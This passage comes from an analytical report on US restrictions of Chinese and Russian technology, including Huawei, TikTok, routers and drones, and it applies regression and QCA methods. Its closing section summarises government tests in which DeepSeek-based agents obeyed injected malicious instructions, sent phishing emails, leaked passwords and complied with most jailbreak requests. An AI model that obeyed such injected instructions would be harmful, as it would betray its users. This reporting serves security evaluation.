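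Dependence can also give officials a reason to act early. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, complained in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) that companies on the Covered List remained in the American market because their products had become part of long-standing supply chains. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the administration was drafting a ban on new Chinese optical transceivers, the parts that move data over fibre-optic cables inside data centres. According to China Economic Review's *White House drafts ban on Chinese data center devices* (2026), the draft ban was the latest attempt to keep Chinese technology out of an advanced American industry before the industry came to depend on it.

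## Alliances and trade negotiations

Huawei sold much the same 5G equipment everywhere, so flaws in it can't explain why Australia banned it in 2018 while Switzerland was using it without apparent restrictions in 2021. Australia did rely more on the United States for its defence than Switzerland did.

American officials spent 2019 and 2020 pressing other countries to keep Huawei out of their networks. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned that Washington might share less intelligence with governments that used its equipment, and in August 2020 the State Department launched the Clean Network, a programme whose members pledged to avoid Chinese suppliers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Huawei Is Winning the 5G Race* counted eight countries besides the United States that had banned Huawei outright, almost all of them close American allies. But four NATO members (Hungary, Iceland,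 the Netherlands and Turkey) still had Huawei in their 5G networks.

### Seventy governments' positions on Huawei

Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023), in *The US Way or Huawei?*, tested what explained these differences. For each of 70 countries with large or medium-sized economies, they searched Google News for the country's name with "Huawei" and "5G", usually read three or four articles, and scored the government's position on Huawei as of 15 October 2021.

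| Score | Position | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses Huawei without apparent restrictions | 18, including Switzerland, Thailand and Saudi Arabia |
| 2 | Open to Huawei, often with trials under way | 23, including Brazil, Austria and South Korea |
| 3 | Considerable restrictions, or phone companies chose other suppliers | 23, including Germany, Canada and India |
| 4 | Full ban | 6: Australia, Japan, Poland, Romania, Sweden and the United Kingdom |

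The researchers used an ordered logit model, which suits outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between steps. In this model, every government has a hidden degree of reluctance about Huawei, which the country's characteristics raise or lower. "Cut points" divide that hidden scale into the four scores, so a government above the highest cut point bans Huawei.

They ran separate models for three explanations. One was the threat from China, measured by a country's economy, its military spending and its distance from Beijing. Another was dependence on American protection, and the last was trade with either power. Dependence on American protection gave the most consistent results:

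| Tie to the United States | Chance of unrestricted use | Chance of a full ban |
|---|---|---|
| No alliance or partnership | 40.69% | 2.13% |
| Alliance or partnership | 20.37% | 5.97% |
| Fewest American troops | 44.38% | 2.23% |
| Most American troops | 5.12% | 25.26% |
| No American arms imports | 31.47% | 3.68% |
| Highest share of arms from America | 7.50% | 18.08% |

Each pair of rows changes one tie and holds the other two at their averages. Hosting American troops mattered more than having a formal alliance, which is plausible because a government that hosts troops has more to lose than one that has only signed a partnership. Countries with larger economies and bigger military budgets were also more likely to reject Huawei, but distance from Beijing made no difference. Countries that imported more from China were somewhat more open to Huawei, but none of the other trade measures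 mattered.

Even governments with strong ties to the United States had a lot of freedom to set their own policies. Japan, Germany and South Korea, which host the most American troops, scored 4, 3 and 2.

The percentages are less precise than they look because only six countries had full bans. The separate models are a bigger problem because the estimate for American troops does not account for a country's wealth, and rich countries can better afford to buy from Ericsson or Nokia. A score of 3 also combines government restrictions with phone companies' own buying decisions, and a government could receive it by signing a 5G security agreement with Washington. The outcome therefore partly measures closeness to the United States as well as policy on Huawei.

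The published results table has errors too. A model with four scores needs three cut points, but the table has five, which would fit the six-score version that the researchers ran as a check. They say that version gave similar but slightly more significant results, so the printed figures may look a little stronger than the main model's. The standard error for Chinese imports also looks like a misprint, because it would make imports by far the strongest predictor, whereas the text says troops were the strongest.

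The study does not measure technical findings. This matters less than usual because the product was the same everywhere. But the study also leaves out how well each government could test it and how much Huawei equipment its phone companies had already installed, both of which varied.

Even if countries that host American troops are more likely to ban Huawei, fear of China could explain both, since it gives a government reason to want the troops and to reject Huawei. India and Vietnam had no American garrisons, but both had territorial disputes with China, and their phone companies were moving away from Huawei or avoiding it.

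*Technology War Frontier* (Li 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, recorded only whether each of 185 countries had restricted Huawei. About one in five had. Countries that received more American weapons were more likely to restrict it, and those that received more Chinese weapons were less likely. Li's estimates imply that a country with the median amount of American arms was about 15 percentage points more likely to restrict Huawei than a country with none. But the thesis counts membership of the Clean Network as a restriction, so it includes Albania, which had not banned anything. It also counts arms delivered up to 2023, after many of the governments had decided whether to restrict Huawei.

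Li also found that countries with more predicted trade with China were more likely to restrict Huawei, and took this as a sign of protectionism. The predictions came from a standard formula based on the size of a country's economy, its distance from China and its continent, so a high figure mostly reflects a big economy. Christie and colleagues had already found that bigger economies were more restrictive, so Li's result can't support the conclusion about protectionism. Li did use actual figures for trade deficits with China, but their effect was weaker and wasn't statistically significant in one version of the model.

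### Bans that governments avoided announcing

*Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma* (Krolikowski and Hall, 2023) traces how three American allies, Japan, Britain and Germany, dealt with Huawei. At the time, none of them had a company that could supply a whole 5G network, so protecting a domestic producer was probably not the main motive. All three governments wanted to keep both their access to American intelligence and their trade with China. Each excluded Huawei, or moved towards excluding it, without openly deciding to.

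Within weeks, in December 2018, Japan's government announced that it would consider security risks as well as price when buying equipment, without naming any company. The big phone companies then said they wouldn't use Huawei in their 5G networks. Days later, the ministry that allocates radio frequencies told applicants to pay attention to the new purchasing policy. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe continued to insist that Japan had not targeted any company or country, and Beijing put little pressure on him. Formally, the policy was a rule about government purchases, rung 2 of the restriction ladder, but it kept Huawei out of the country's 5G networks.

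British experts disagreed about Huawei. Intelligence officials had warned about the company since 2008, but the agency responsible for network security thought it could manage the risk, and in 2019 a parliamentary committee found "no technological grounds" for a ban. In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government decided to keep Huawei out of the sensitive core of the network and limit high-risk suppliers to 35% of the rest. Thirty-eight Conservative members of Parliament soon backed an attempt to exclude Huawei altogether, and by May the rebels had enough votes to defeat the government.

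In May 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from American chip technology. In July Britain announced a full ban on Huawei equipment in its 5G networks, which ministers presented as the unavoidable result of the American rule. The rule did make Huawei's products harder to check. But British testers had already reported serious flaws before ministers capped Huawei's share of access networks at 35% in January, so those flaws can't explain the change to a ban six months later. "We are caught," Boris Johnson's chief of staff told a Huawei lobbyist that year, according to leaked minutes.

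Germany's experts were divided as well, and its government took longer. The head of the federal cyber security agency said his office could control the risk, while the foreign intelligence service wanted Huawei out. Deutsche Telekom staff privately called a ban "Armageddon" and estimated that replacing the equipment would take five years and cost €3 billion. A 2021 law let the interior ministry judge suppliers on political as well as technical grounds, but did not name any. In July 2024 the government agreed with phone companies that they would remove Huawei from their core networks by the end of 2026 and replace its management software in the rest of their networks by the end of 2029.

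Expert disagreement coincided with delay in Britain and Germany, but Japan's speed has another explanation. Its government assigns radio frequencies directly, which gives it leverage over phone companies that Britain and Germany lack because they auction theirs. Three countries are also too few to separate these causes, and Krolikowski and Hall chose them to develop an idea rather than test one.

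The idea does explain why governments might hide a ban. After Australia openly excluded Huawei, Beijing denounced the decision and cut purchases of Australian goods. An ally that depends on the United States for security and on China for trade has good reason to satisfy Washington without provoking Beijing. Counting only announced bans would therefore understate how many allies followed the American lead.

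### What Washington shelved after the truce

The United States is harder for Beijing to threaten than Japan or Germany, but it depends on China for rare earths, metals used in motors, electronics and weapons. China controls most of the world's rare earth processing and tightened its export rules during the trade war of 2025. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce that October. Beijing delayed the restrictions, and Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The Commerce Department has extended that suspension to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026).

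In February 2026 Reuters reported that the administration had also shelved a series of measures against Chinese technology. The report, carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, relied on unnamed sources. They said Commerce officials had put on hold a ban on sales of TP-Link routers, a ban on China Telecom's American operations, limits on the internet businesses of two other Chinese carriers, and measures against Chinese data centre equipment and Chinese electric trucks and buses. Two sources said that after the truce, department leaders told the office that polices foreign technology to "focus on Iran and Russia". The department had removed the office's head in January.

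This is close to a clean test of exposure, because the routers, trucks and carriers had not become safer between October and February. However, TP-Link had suggested ways to address the department's concerns, which might have led to a milder rule anyway. Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler had also held up the measures for much of 2025, saying he needed support from the White House and the Commerce Secretary. The truce therefore didn't cause all of the delay, but the instruction to concentrate on Iran and Russia is hard to explain without the truce.

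Trump had made a similar deal before. In 2018, during an earlier round of trade talks, he eased the export ban that had nearly shut down ZTE, after Xi raised the matter with him.

The truce did not stop all restrictions:

| Measure | Agency | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on China Telecom's US operations | Commerce | Named Chinese company | Shelved by February 2026 |
| Ban on TP-Link routers | Commerce | Named company | Shelved by February 2026 |
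| Ban on Chinese electric trucks and buses | Commerce | Chinese products | Shelved by February 2026 |
| Limits on Chinese data centre equipment | Commerce | Chinese products | Shelved by February 2026, under consideration again by August |
| Block on new foreign-made drones | FCC | Every foreign country, with harsher terms for DJI and Autel | Took effect December 2025 |
| Block on new foreign-made routers | FCC | Every foreign country | Took effect March 2026 |
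| Wider ban on older Huawei and ZTE equipment | FCC | Named Chinese companies | Reported June 2026 |

Levi Li (2026) reported the Huawei and ZTE measure in *US widens China tech ban to include legacy Huawei, ZTE equipment*. Hendel and Desrochers (2026) described the renewed interest in data centre equipment in *Trump’s China crackdown could target AI data center gear*.

TP-Link avoided a ban aimed at it specifically but was later covered by a ban on all foreign routers. Its newest routers were still off the American market in November 2026, according to Slashdot's *Trump Admin Still Won't Let TP-Link Sell Routers In US* (2026). Such a rule affects Chinese manufacturers most without singling out China, much as Abe's purchasing policy did in Japan. Officials may have preferred it partly to avoid offending Beijing, but they also wanted factories in the United States, and that goal alone would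 explain a rule covering every country. The FCC's wider ban on older Huawei equipment shows that naming Chinese companies was still possible during the truce.

The FCC has no choice about listings, while the Commerce Secretary can choose to do nothing, and this difference may also explain part of the split between the agencies. In *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept*, the lawyer Peter Jeydel argues that the FCC's listings raise serious questions about what the Commerce office is now for.

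### How the TikTok deal was reached

Trade bargaining affected TikTok even more directly. Beijing could block any full sale, because Chinese export rules had covered recommendation algorithms like TikTok's since 2020. The 2024 law allowed the president to grant a 90-day extension only if binding agreements for a sale were in place, and there were none when Trump took office. He postponed enforcement anyway, through five executive orders. The fifth, the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, lists the first four.

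| Order signed | Enforcement delayed until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

A sale of TikTok's US business came close in April 2025, but Trump announced steep tariffs on Chinese goods. He told reporters that China had changed its mind because of the tariffs, and that it would have approved the deal within minutes if he had cut them a little. The two governments reached a deal in principle in September, during wider trade talks in Madrid. By Trump's account, Chinese approval depended partly on tariffs, which are unrelated to the data the app can collect.

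ByteDance and TikTok signed binding agreements in December 2025, according to the Associated Press' account of an internal memo, published in Fortune (2025). The deal closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the last deadline. The American software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each took 15% of a new American company. ByteDance kept 19.9%, according to Schulze's *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (2026). Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold nearly a third, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). The new company's seven directors include TikTok's chief executive and a managing director of Jeff Yass's firm, Susquehanna.

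The price was about $14 billion, roughly what analysts think TikTok earns from American advertising in a year. That is very low for a company of its size, but ByteDance still owns the valuable algorithm. It licenses the algorithm to the new company, which will retrain it on American users' data while Oracle checks compliance with the security terms.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) defended the deal by citing majority American ownership, a board with security credentials and strict rules on data. ByteDance's stake is also below the law's 20% limit. The algorithm licence is harder to defend, because the law says a sale must end any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on running a recommendation algorithm. The law also lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies, and in the White House's *Executive Order 14352* (2025) Trump decided that this one did.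 Whether retraining a licensed algorithm counts as cooperation is at least debatable, and Congress had rejected an earlier plan that, like this one, relied on Oracle to guard the data.

The administration has since treated the problem as solved. Techdirt's *bytedance* page, whose writers thought the original fears were overblown, reported in July 2026 that government lawyers now consider TikTok acceptable on federal devices, despite the 2022 ban. Some members of Congress are less satisfied. *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* (Rozen, 2026) reported that a House committee had arranged to question the American company's security chief about Chinese involvement. The company pulled out. A public round table is now due on 15 December, according to *The Information* (2026), a summary by the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ of the American technology site's reporting.

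### Security for rare earths

Critics say the administration gave up security to protect mineral supplies. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Reuters it was "ironic" that Washington was trying to escape Beijing's leverage over rare earths while letting Beijing gain new leverage over telecoms, data centres and electric vehicles. David Feith, who served in both Trump administrations, warned that Chinese hardware could leave American data centres under remote control from China. The criticism is strongest for long-lasting equipment, because companies can install a lot of it during even a twelve-month pause, and removing it is slow and expensive, as the Huawei removal programme showed.

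The Commerce Department replied that it was actively using its powers against foreign technology and would continue to do so, but the shelved measures make that hard to accept as a full answer. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, gave a better explanation. She said Beijing had made clear that stable relations meant no more technology restrictions, and that its willingness to cut off rare earths "ties the president's hands". Rare earths go into weapons, so protecting the supply also protects national security. On that view, officials chose to avoid an immediate and certain harm at the risk of a possible later one. That choice is defensible, though the administration has not publicly defended it in those terms.

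The bargain still restrained officials months later. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the government was holding back approved Entity List entries for those companies to avoid friction with Beijing. *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported in November that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled curbs on Nvidia's chip sales to China that Trump had approved three times.

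The United States issued new chip curbs later that month, and the truce survived. China extended its pause on export controls for gallium, germanium and antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). American officials may therefore have had more room to act than they thought when they shelved the other measures. But Xi wants calm relations with Washington before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, and Beijing is waiting to see how strictly the Americans enforce the new rules. Its restraint in November therefore doesn't show how it would have reacted to a ban on TP-Link or China Telecom a year earlier.

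## Which predictors fit the record when combined

Each explanation so far fits some cases. Rivals campaigned against TikTok and DJI but not, as far as anyone knows, against Kaspersky. The trade truce delayed a ban on TP-Link's routers but not the block on every foreign router. Researchers usually weigh several causes at once with a regression, as Christie and colleagues did for 70 governments' policies on Huawei, but there are too few American product bans for that.

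### How the method works

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), introduced by the American sociologist Charles Ragin in 1987, is meant for small numbers of cases. The researcher codes each case yes or no on an outcome and on each condition that might cause it, then looks for conditions, or combinations of them, that nearly always occur with the outcome. The method allows for several routes to the same result. It also allows a condition to have different effects depending on which others it is combined with, according to *Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)*, a briefing from the English education charity TASO.

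Two numbers summarise how well a condition fits:

- Consistency: of the cases with the condition, the share that also have the outcome.
- Coverage: of the cases with the outcome, the share that also have the condition.

Ragin's *Set Relations in Social Research* (2006) illustrates consistency and coverage with invented figures on education and poverty. Of 1,529 people with high educational achievement, 1,474 are not poor, so consistency is 1,474 ÷ 1,529 = 0.96. In total, 4,520 people are not poor, so coverage is 1,474 ÷ 4,520 = 0.33. Almost everyone with high educational achievement avoids poverty, but they make up only a third of the people who do.

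Ragin thinks it is hard to claim a real connection when consistency is below 0.75. He also finds 17 out of 20 more convincing than three out of three, because a perfect score from very few cases could easily be luck. High coverage can be meaningless too. Almost every American heroin addict once drank milk, for example, but that doesn't explain the addiction.

Zhang (2024), in *Explaining various policy responses of Britain and Germany to different Chinese investments*, applied qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) to 16 decisions, including both countries' decisions on Huawei's 5G equipment, and found two routes to approval. The first combined a political climate friendly to Chinese investment, no serious security risk and no strong opposition among ministers (consistency 0.99). The second combined a large economic loss from refusing with no serious security risk (consistency 0.90).

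These scores are less impressive than they look. In Zhang's data, the absence of a serious security risk is enough to separate all ten approvals from all six rejections. But Zhang judged the risk partly by how smoothly the decision went and whether officials accepted safeguards. A government that rejects a deal has usually rejected the safeguards offered with it, so this condition is nearly the same as the outcome. The codes for the American cases should therefore rest on facts that outsiders could observe before officials decided.

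### Ten products and seven conditions

The ten cases are Huawei's network equipment, Kaspersky, TikTok, DJI and the six comparison products. The outcome is a nationwide legal restriction on rung 3 or higher by December 2026, meaning at least a block on new models. The conditions are:

- Adversary: the maker answers to China or Russia, or American officials believe it does.
- Flaw: somebody has published a demonstrated flaw or confirmed misuse.
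- Attention: the product was a leading national news story in the year before.
- Rivals: competitors paid for a documented campaign or lobbied for restrictions.
- Substitute: ordinary buyers could get a comparable product from a friendly country.
- Cheap switch: a typical user could change products without buying equipment or losing income.
- Truce: the trade truce of autumn 2025 was in force.

Restricted products get the codes that applied when they first reached rung 3. The others get the codes for December 2026. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

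| Product | Adversary | Flaw | Attention | Rivals | Substitute | Cheap switch | Truce | Rung 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei equipment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kaspersky | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| TikTok | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DJI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| TP-Link routers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Solar inverters | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
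| Huawei chips in other brands | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Port cranes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Contec monitor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Temu | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Several of these codes are judgement calls. Kaspersky gets 0 for attention because the nationwide ban came in 2024, long after the headlines. DJI gets 0 for a substitute because hobbyists had no comparable drone to buy. TikTok is hard to code because its viewers could switch apps quickly, but its video creators stood to lose income. The cranes' outcome is 0 because the government imposed security orders and limits but no general block on new models. Coding it 1 would raise the consistency of only adversary and truce, the two conditions the cranes meet.

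### One condition at a time

Seven of the ten products reached rung 3, so a predictor needs a consistency above about 0.70 to do better than a condition unrelated to restrictions.

| Condition | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 7 of 10 = 0.70 | 7 of 7 = 1.00 |
| Flaw | 6 of 8 = 0.75 | 6 of 7 = 0.86 |
| Attention | 2 of 2 = 1.00 | 2 of 7 = 0.29 |
| Rivals | 3 of 3 = 1.00 | 3 of 7 = 0.43 |
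| Substitute | 6 of 8 = 0.75 | 6 of 7 = 0.86 |
| Cheap switch | 1 of 2 = 0.50 | 1 of 7 = 0.14 |
| Truce | 4 of 7 = 0.57 | 4 of 7 = 0.57 |

A hostile home country has perfect coverage because the comparison includes only products that have one or are suspected of having one, so this predictor can't explain why some were banned and others ignored. Flaws and substitutes predict bans barely better than the base rate.

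Attention and rival lobbying have perfect consistency, meaning that every product with either condition was restricted, but attention was present in only two cases and rival lobbying in three. Seven of the ten products were restricted, so three drawn at random would all be restricted 29% of the time (7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8), and two would both be restricted 47% of the time. Each condition also leaves most of the restrictions unexplained.

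The truce's score is hard to interpret because every unrestricted product is coded as of December 2026, when the truce is in force. None of them could have counted as a case without a truce.

### Combinations

A flaw that officials can point to and an available substitute together predict rung 3 slightly less consistently than either does alone. Seven products had both, and five of them reached rung 3, a consistency of 0.71. The best-known theories suggest the combination should predict better, because a flaw should matter more when buyers have an alternative.

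The best broad combination is having a substitute but being costly to switch from. Five of the six products that fit it reached rung 3 (0.83), with coverage of 5 of 7 (0.71). This is more likely because the "costly" products are mostly hardware, where the FCC can block new models without making anyone replace old ones, than because governments prefer to restrict things that are expensive to replace.

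Adding a second route, through rival lobbying, accounts for DJI. Seven products then fit at least one route, and all of them except Contec reached rung 3, a consistency of 0.86. The two routes also cover six of the seven products that reached rung 3, a coverage of 0.86, and miss only Kaspersky.

No combination of the seven conditions can classify Contec's monitor correctly without misclassifying another case. The monitor, TP-Link's routers and the inverters have identical codes on all seven, but the monitor is the only one officials left alone. Such contradictions are normal in QCA, according to *Set analysis*, a book chapter on the method. This one suggests that something outside the seven conditions matters.

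There are also far too many conditions for ten products. Seven yes-or-no conditions allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and the products fill only seven of them. Zhang cites a rule of thumb that four conditions need at least 11 or 12 cases. With enough conditions and few enough cases, somebody could find a combination that perfectly fits almost any outcome.

### Two doubtful codes

Temu's code for attention could be wrong, because tens of millions of Americans know the app, several states have sued its owner, and nobody has counted its news coverage. TikTok's outcome code is also doubtful. The law put it on rung 4, but the government never enforced the ban, so a researcher coding what happened in practice would give it 0.

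| Condition | Original consistency | Temu's attention = 1 | TikTok's outcome = 0 | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rivals | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Flaw | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Substitute, costly to switch | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Base rate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Changing two of the 80 entries drops every result in the table below Ragin's 0.75 threshold. Rival lobbying holds up better than attention but ends only slightly above the base rate. None of the seven conditions reliably predicts restrictions, alone or in these combinations.

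### The same products a year earlier

The most informative test is to code the same ten products as of 1 December 2025. Only Huawei's equipment, Kaspersky and TikTok had reached rung 3 by then. DJI, TP-Link, the inverters and Huawei's chips reached it in the next eleven months, which raised the share of restricted products from three in ten to seven in ten. Their codes for the supposed causes did not change in that time, because the truce had already begun, the flaws were already public, and the substitutes were the same.

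The procedure changed in December 2025, when the FCC began to receive findings from a body that the White House had convened. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) calls this a departure from past practice. Drones, routers and inverters went on the list this way. The chips came later, through a change in the FCC's own rules.

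That points to a missing condition, which is whether an office that can block sales on security grounds has taken up the product. The Commerce Department, the FCC or Congress had done so for all seven restricted products. Among the unrestricted products, the FDA handled Contec, state attorneys general handled Temu, and the Coast Guard handled the cranes. Consistency and coverage are both 7 of 7. But a condition picked after seeing the outcomes will naturally fit them, and this one comes close to Zhang's problem, since offices with that power mostly take up products they are inclined to restrict.

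TP-Link shows that an office can have a case, the power to act and a finished assessment, and still not impose a ban. The Commerce Department had been investigating the company since 2024. In October 2025 Bloomberg's *US Weighs Action Against China-Linked Router Giant TP-Link* (2025) reported that the department's threat assessment had been ready for some time and that officials were suddenly pushing it forward. Three weeks later the United States and China reached a truce, and the department shelved the ban.

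Routers also allow a rare comparison between makers from different countries. In September 2026 the Taiwanese company Asus got an exemption from the router block until March 2028 (TechSpot's *Asus routers escape US router ban, but TP-Link is still waiting* (2026)). Zyxel, another Taiwanese company, and EnGenius have since received exemptions (Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers*). TP-Link was still waiting in late November. The product, the rule and the truce are the same for all four, so suspected ties to China are the obvious explanation, but applicants must also promise American production, and the quality of those promises may differ.

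### What the arithmetic can't settle

The choice of comparison cases can decide the result. Most of these products were included because somebody had published a flaw in them, so the table can hardly test whether flaws matter. Adding Pinduoduo, which had severe flaws and few American users, would cut the consistency of flaws from 0.75 to 0.67 (6 of 9). Adding 20 unrestricted Chinese kitchen appliances would cut the consistency of an adversary-state maker from 0.70 to 0.23 (7 of 30). The appliances would show that Chinese ownership alone doesn't get a product banned, which is true but can't be seen in the original ten cases.

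It is hard to tell whether attention led to government action or resulted from it, because much of the news about Huawei and TikTok covered what governments were doing to them. If only coverage that officials hadn't prompted counted, Huawei might no longer score 1 on attention.

Timing is an even bigger problem for lobbying as a predictor. The known campaigns against Huawei, TikTok and DJI all began after officials had started to worry, so if only earlier campaigns counted, no case would be coded as having one. Rivals may choose targets that are already in trouble, in which case lobbying would predict every case correctly even if it had no effect.

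The official explanation could still be right if the government had secret proof against the seven restricted products and none against the other three. Exposure would then predict all ten outcomes, and nobody outside the government could tell. This is hard to believe for the recent cases, because officials would have had to obtain proof about drones, routers and inverters within a few months of each other, and about French and Japanese models as well as Chinese ones. Secret evidence remains a real possibility for Huawei, and for Kaspersky in 2017.

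The cut-off date matters too, since Contec and Temu may only be slow cases.

### The combined rule

The rule that fits best has four parts, because different causes explain whether officials act, when they act, what they do and whether they follow through. The rule is based more on the dated comparisons than on the consistency scores, and it applies to the United States.

| Question | Prediction | What would count against it |
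|---|---|---|
| Does action come? | A foreign product reaches rung 3 only after an office that can block sales on security grounds takes it up, and when its maker has suspected ties to an adversary or the White House wants the product made at home. Published flaws alone don't get it there. | A nationwide block on Contec's monitors by the end of 2027 with the FDA still in charge |
| When? | On the deadline, if Congress has set one. Otherwise when political conditions favour a measure that officials have already prepared. During a trade truce, Commerce Department bans on Chinese companies or products wait, while FCC blocks covering every country go ahead. | A Commerce ban on TP-Link or China Telecom while the truce holds |
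| In what form? | A block on new models if many people own the product. Removal only if few do and the government pays. | An order to remove a widely owned device without compensation |
| Does the government enforce it? | Agency listings take effect at once. A ban that depends on the president stalls if a huge number of people use the product every day. | A president cutting off an app with more than 100 million American users |

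The prediction about whether action comes identifies only which products are at risk, not which of them an office will take up, and the cases help little with that. Drones and routers had persistent critics in Congress, but so do Chinese medical devices. A published vulnerability makes a warning more likely but doesn't determine who handles the problem afterwards.

The truce prediction can be tested if relations with Beijing worsen. One source in The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* said the new head of the Commerce office could then revive some of the shelved measures. If relations worsen and the measures stay shelved, the truce was probably an excuse for a department that didn't want to act anyway. The list of shelved measures isn't enough to show whether the truce stopped them, because reporters compiled it by looking for measures that had stopped.

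The prediction about form is supported by the most cases. Four of the seven restrictions block new models only, and the one removal order came with federal money, though the money arrived late. Products at the same level of restriction can still be treated differently. The law firm Steptoe points out that a category listing doesn't count as naming the manufacturer, so TP-Link isn't subject to FCC rules and penalties that apply to Huawei.

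Goel and colleagues think the newer listings are hard to undo in court. But Wallsten, of the Technology Policy Institute, argues that the slower process the FCC used for Huawei was better able to survive a legal challenge. DJI's lawsuit may show who is right, and a win for DJI would weaken the prediction that agency listings last.

The prediction about presidents rests on a single case, TikTok. Trump had several reasons to spare the app, and its huge audience may not have been the deciding reason.

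## Chinese AI chatbots and open-weight models as a test

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released a reasoning model called R1 that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model. Within a week its free chatbot topped the download chart in Apple's US App Store. On 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company, because investors feared that cheap models would need fewer chips.

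Chinese AI models were not among the ten products behind the combined rule, so they can be used to test it. By December 2026 the federal government had gone no further than rung 2, a ban on government use. Several simpler theories predict a wider ban by then, because the models had caused a shock that Americans felt in their pension funds, at least one American rival had asked for a ban, and testers had published serious flaws.

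### A chatbot in China and a model on an American server

One way to use a DeepSeek model is through the company's app or website, which send users' questions to servers in China, according to its privacy policy. DeepSeek can keep the text, and the Chinese authorities can demand it. The company can also change the model at any time.

A business can instead download an open-weight model, which is a file of numbers called weights, and run it on its own machines or rented American ones. No data goes back to the developer unless someone sets up a connection.

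| Risk | DeepSeek's own app or website | Downloaded weights on American servers |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | The company holds users' questions in China | The developer receives nothing |
| Censorship | In the model's training, and in filters on the service | In the model's training, though users can retrain it |
| Insecure or hidden behaviour | The company can introduce it at any time | Fixed on the day of the download, and hard to find |
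| Stripped safeguards | The company can block a user | Anyone can remove the safeguards |
| Dependence | The company can end the service | The copy keeps working, but later versions may cost more or never arrive |

A Chinese AI chatbot resembles TikTok and Kaspersky's software because the company controls the data and the updates. The main argument for the other restrictions is that a manufacturer can send out a hostile update after testing. That argument does not apply to downloaded model weights, because the user decides whether to replace the file. The remaining worry is that the file already contains something harmful.

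Users can retrain an open-weight model to remove some of the behavior they don't like. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings.

### The app and the open database

The worst finding about DeepSeek's service was a careless security lapse. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys to the company's systems. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it.

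A week later NowSecure, which tests mobile apps, reported that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some data about the phone without encryption. Another firm, Feroot Security, found code in the login page of DeepSeek's website that could send information to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier that the FCC has kept out of the American market. Researchers who tested logins from North America saw no data go to China Mobile but couldn't rule it out for other users.

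South Korea's privacy regulator announced in April 2025 that DeepSeek had been passing the text of questions to a Beijing affiliate of ByteDance without users' consent. DeepSeek said it had stopped.

The House Select Committee on China had concluded a week earlier that the website and app act as "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", CyberScoop reported. The path exists, but no published evidence shows that Chinese intelligence has read the data. The chatbot's grade is therefore "demonstrated flaw or undisclosed data flow", the same as Kaspersky's and below TikTok's.

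### What government testers found in the weights

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, has a unit called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that evaluates Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It produced three security results:

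- Hijacking. The testers built agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself, and fed them malicious instructions in a simulated environment. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times likelier to obey than agents running leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or gave away passwords.
- Jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its safety training. With a common technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
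- Propaganda. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

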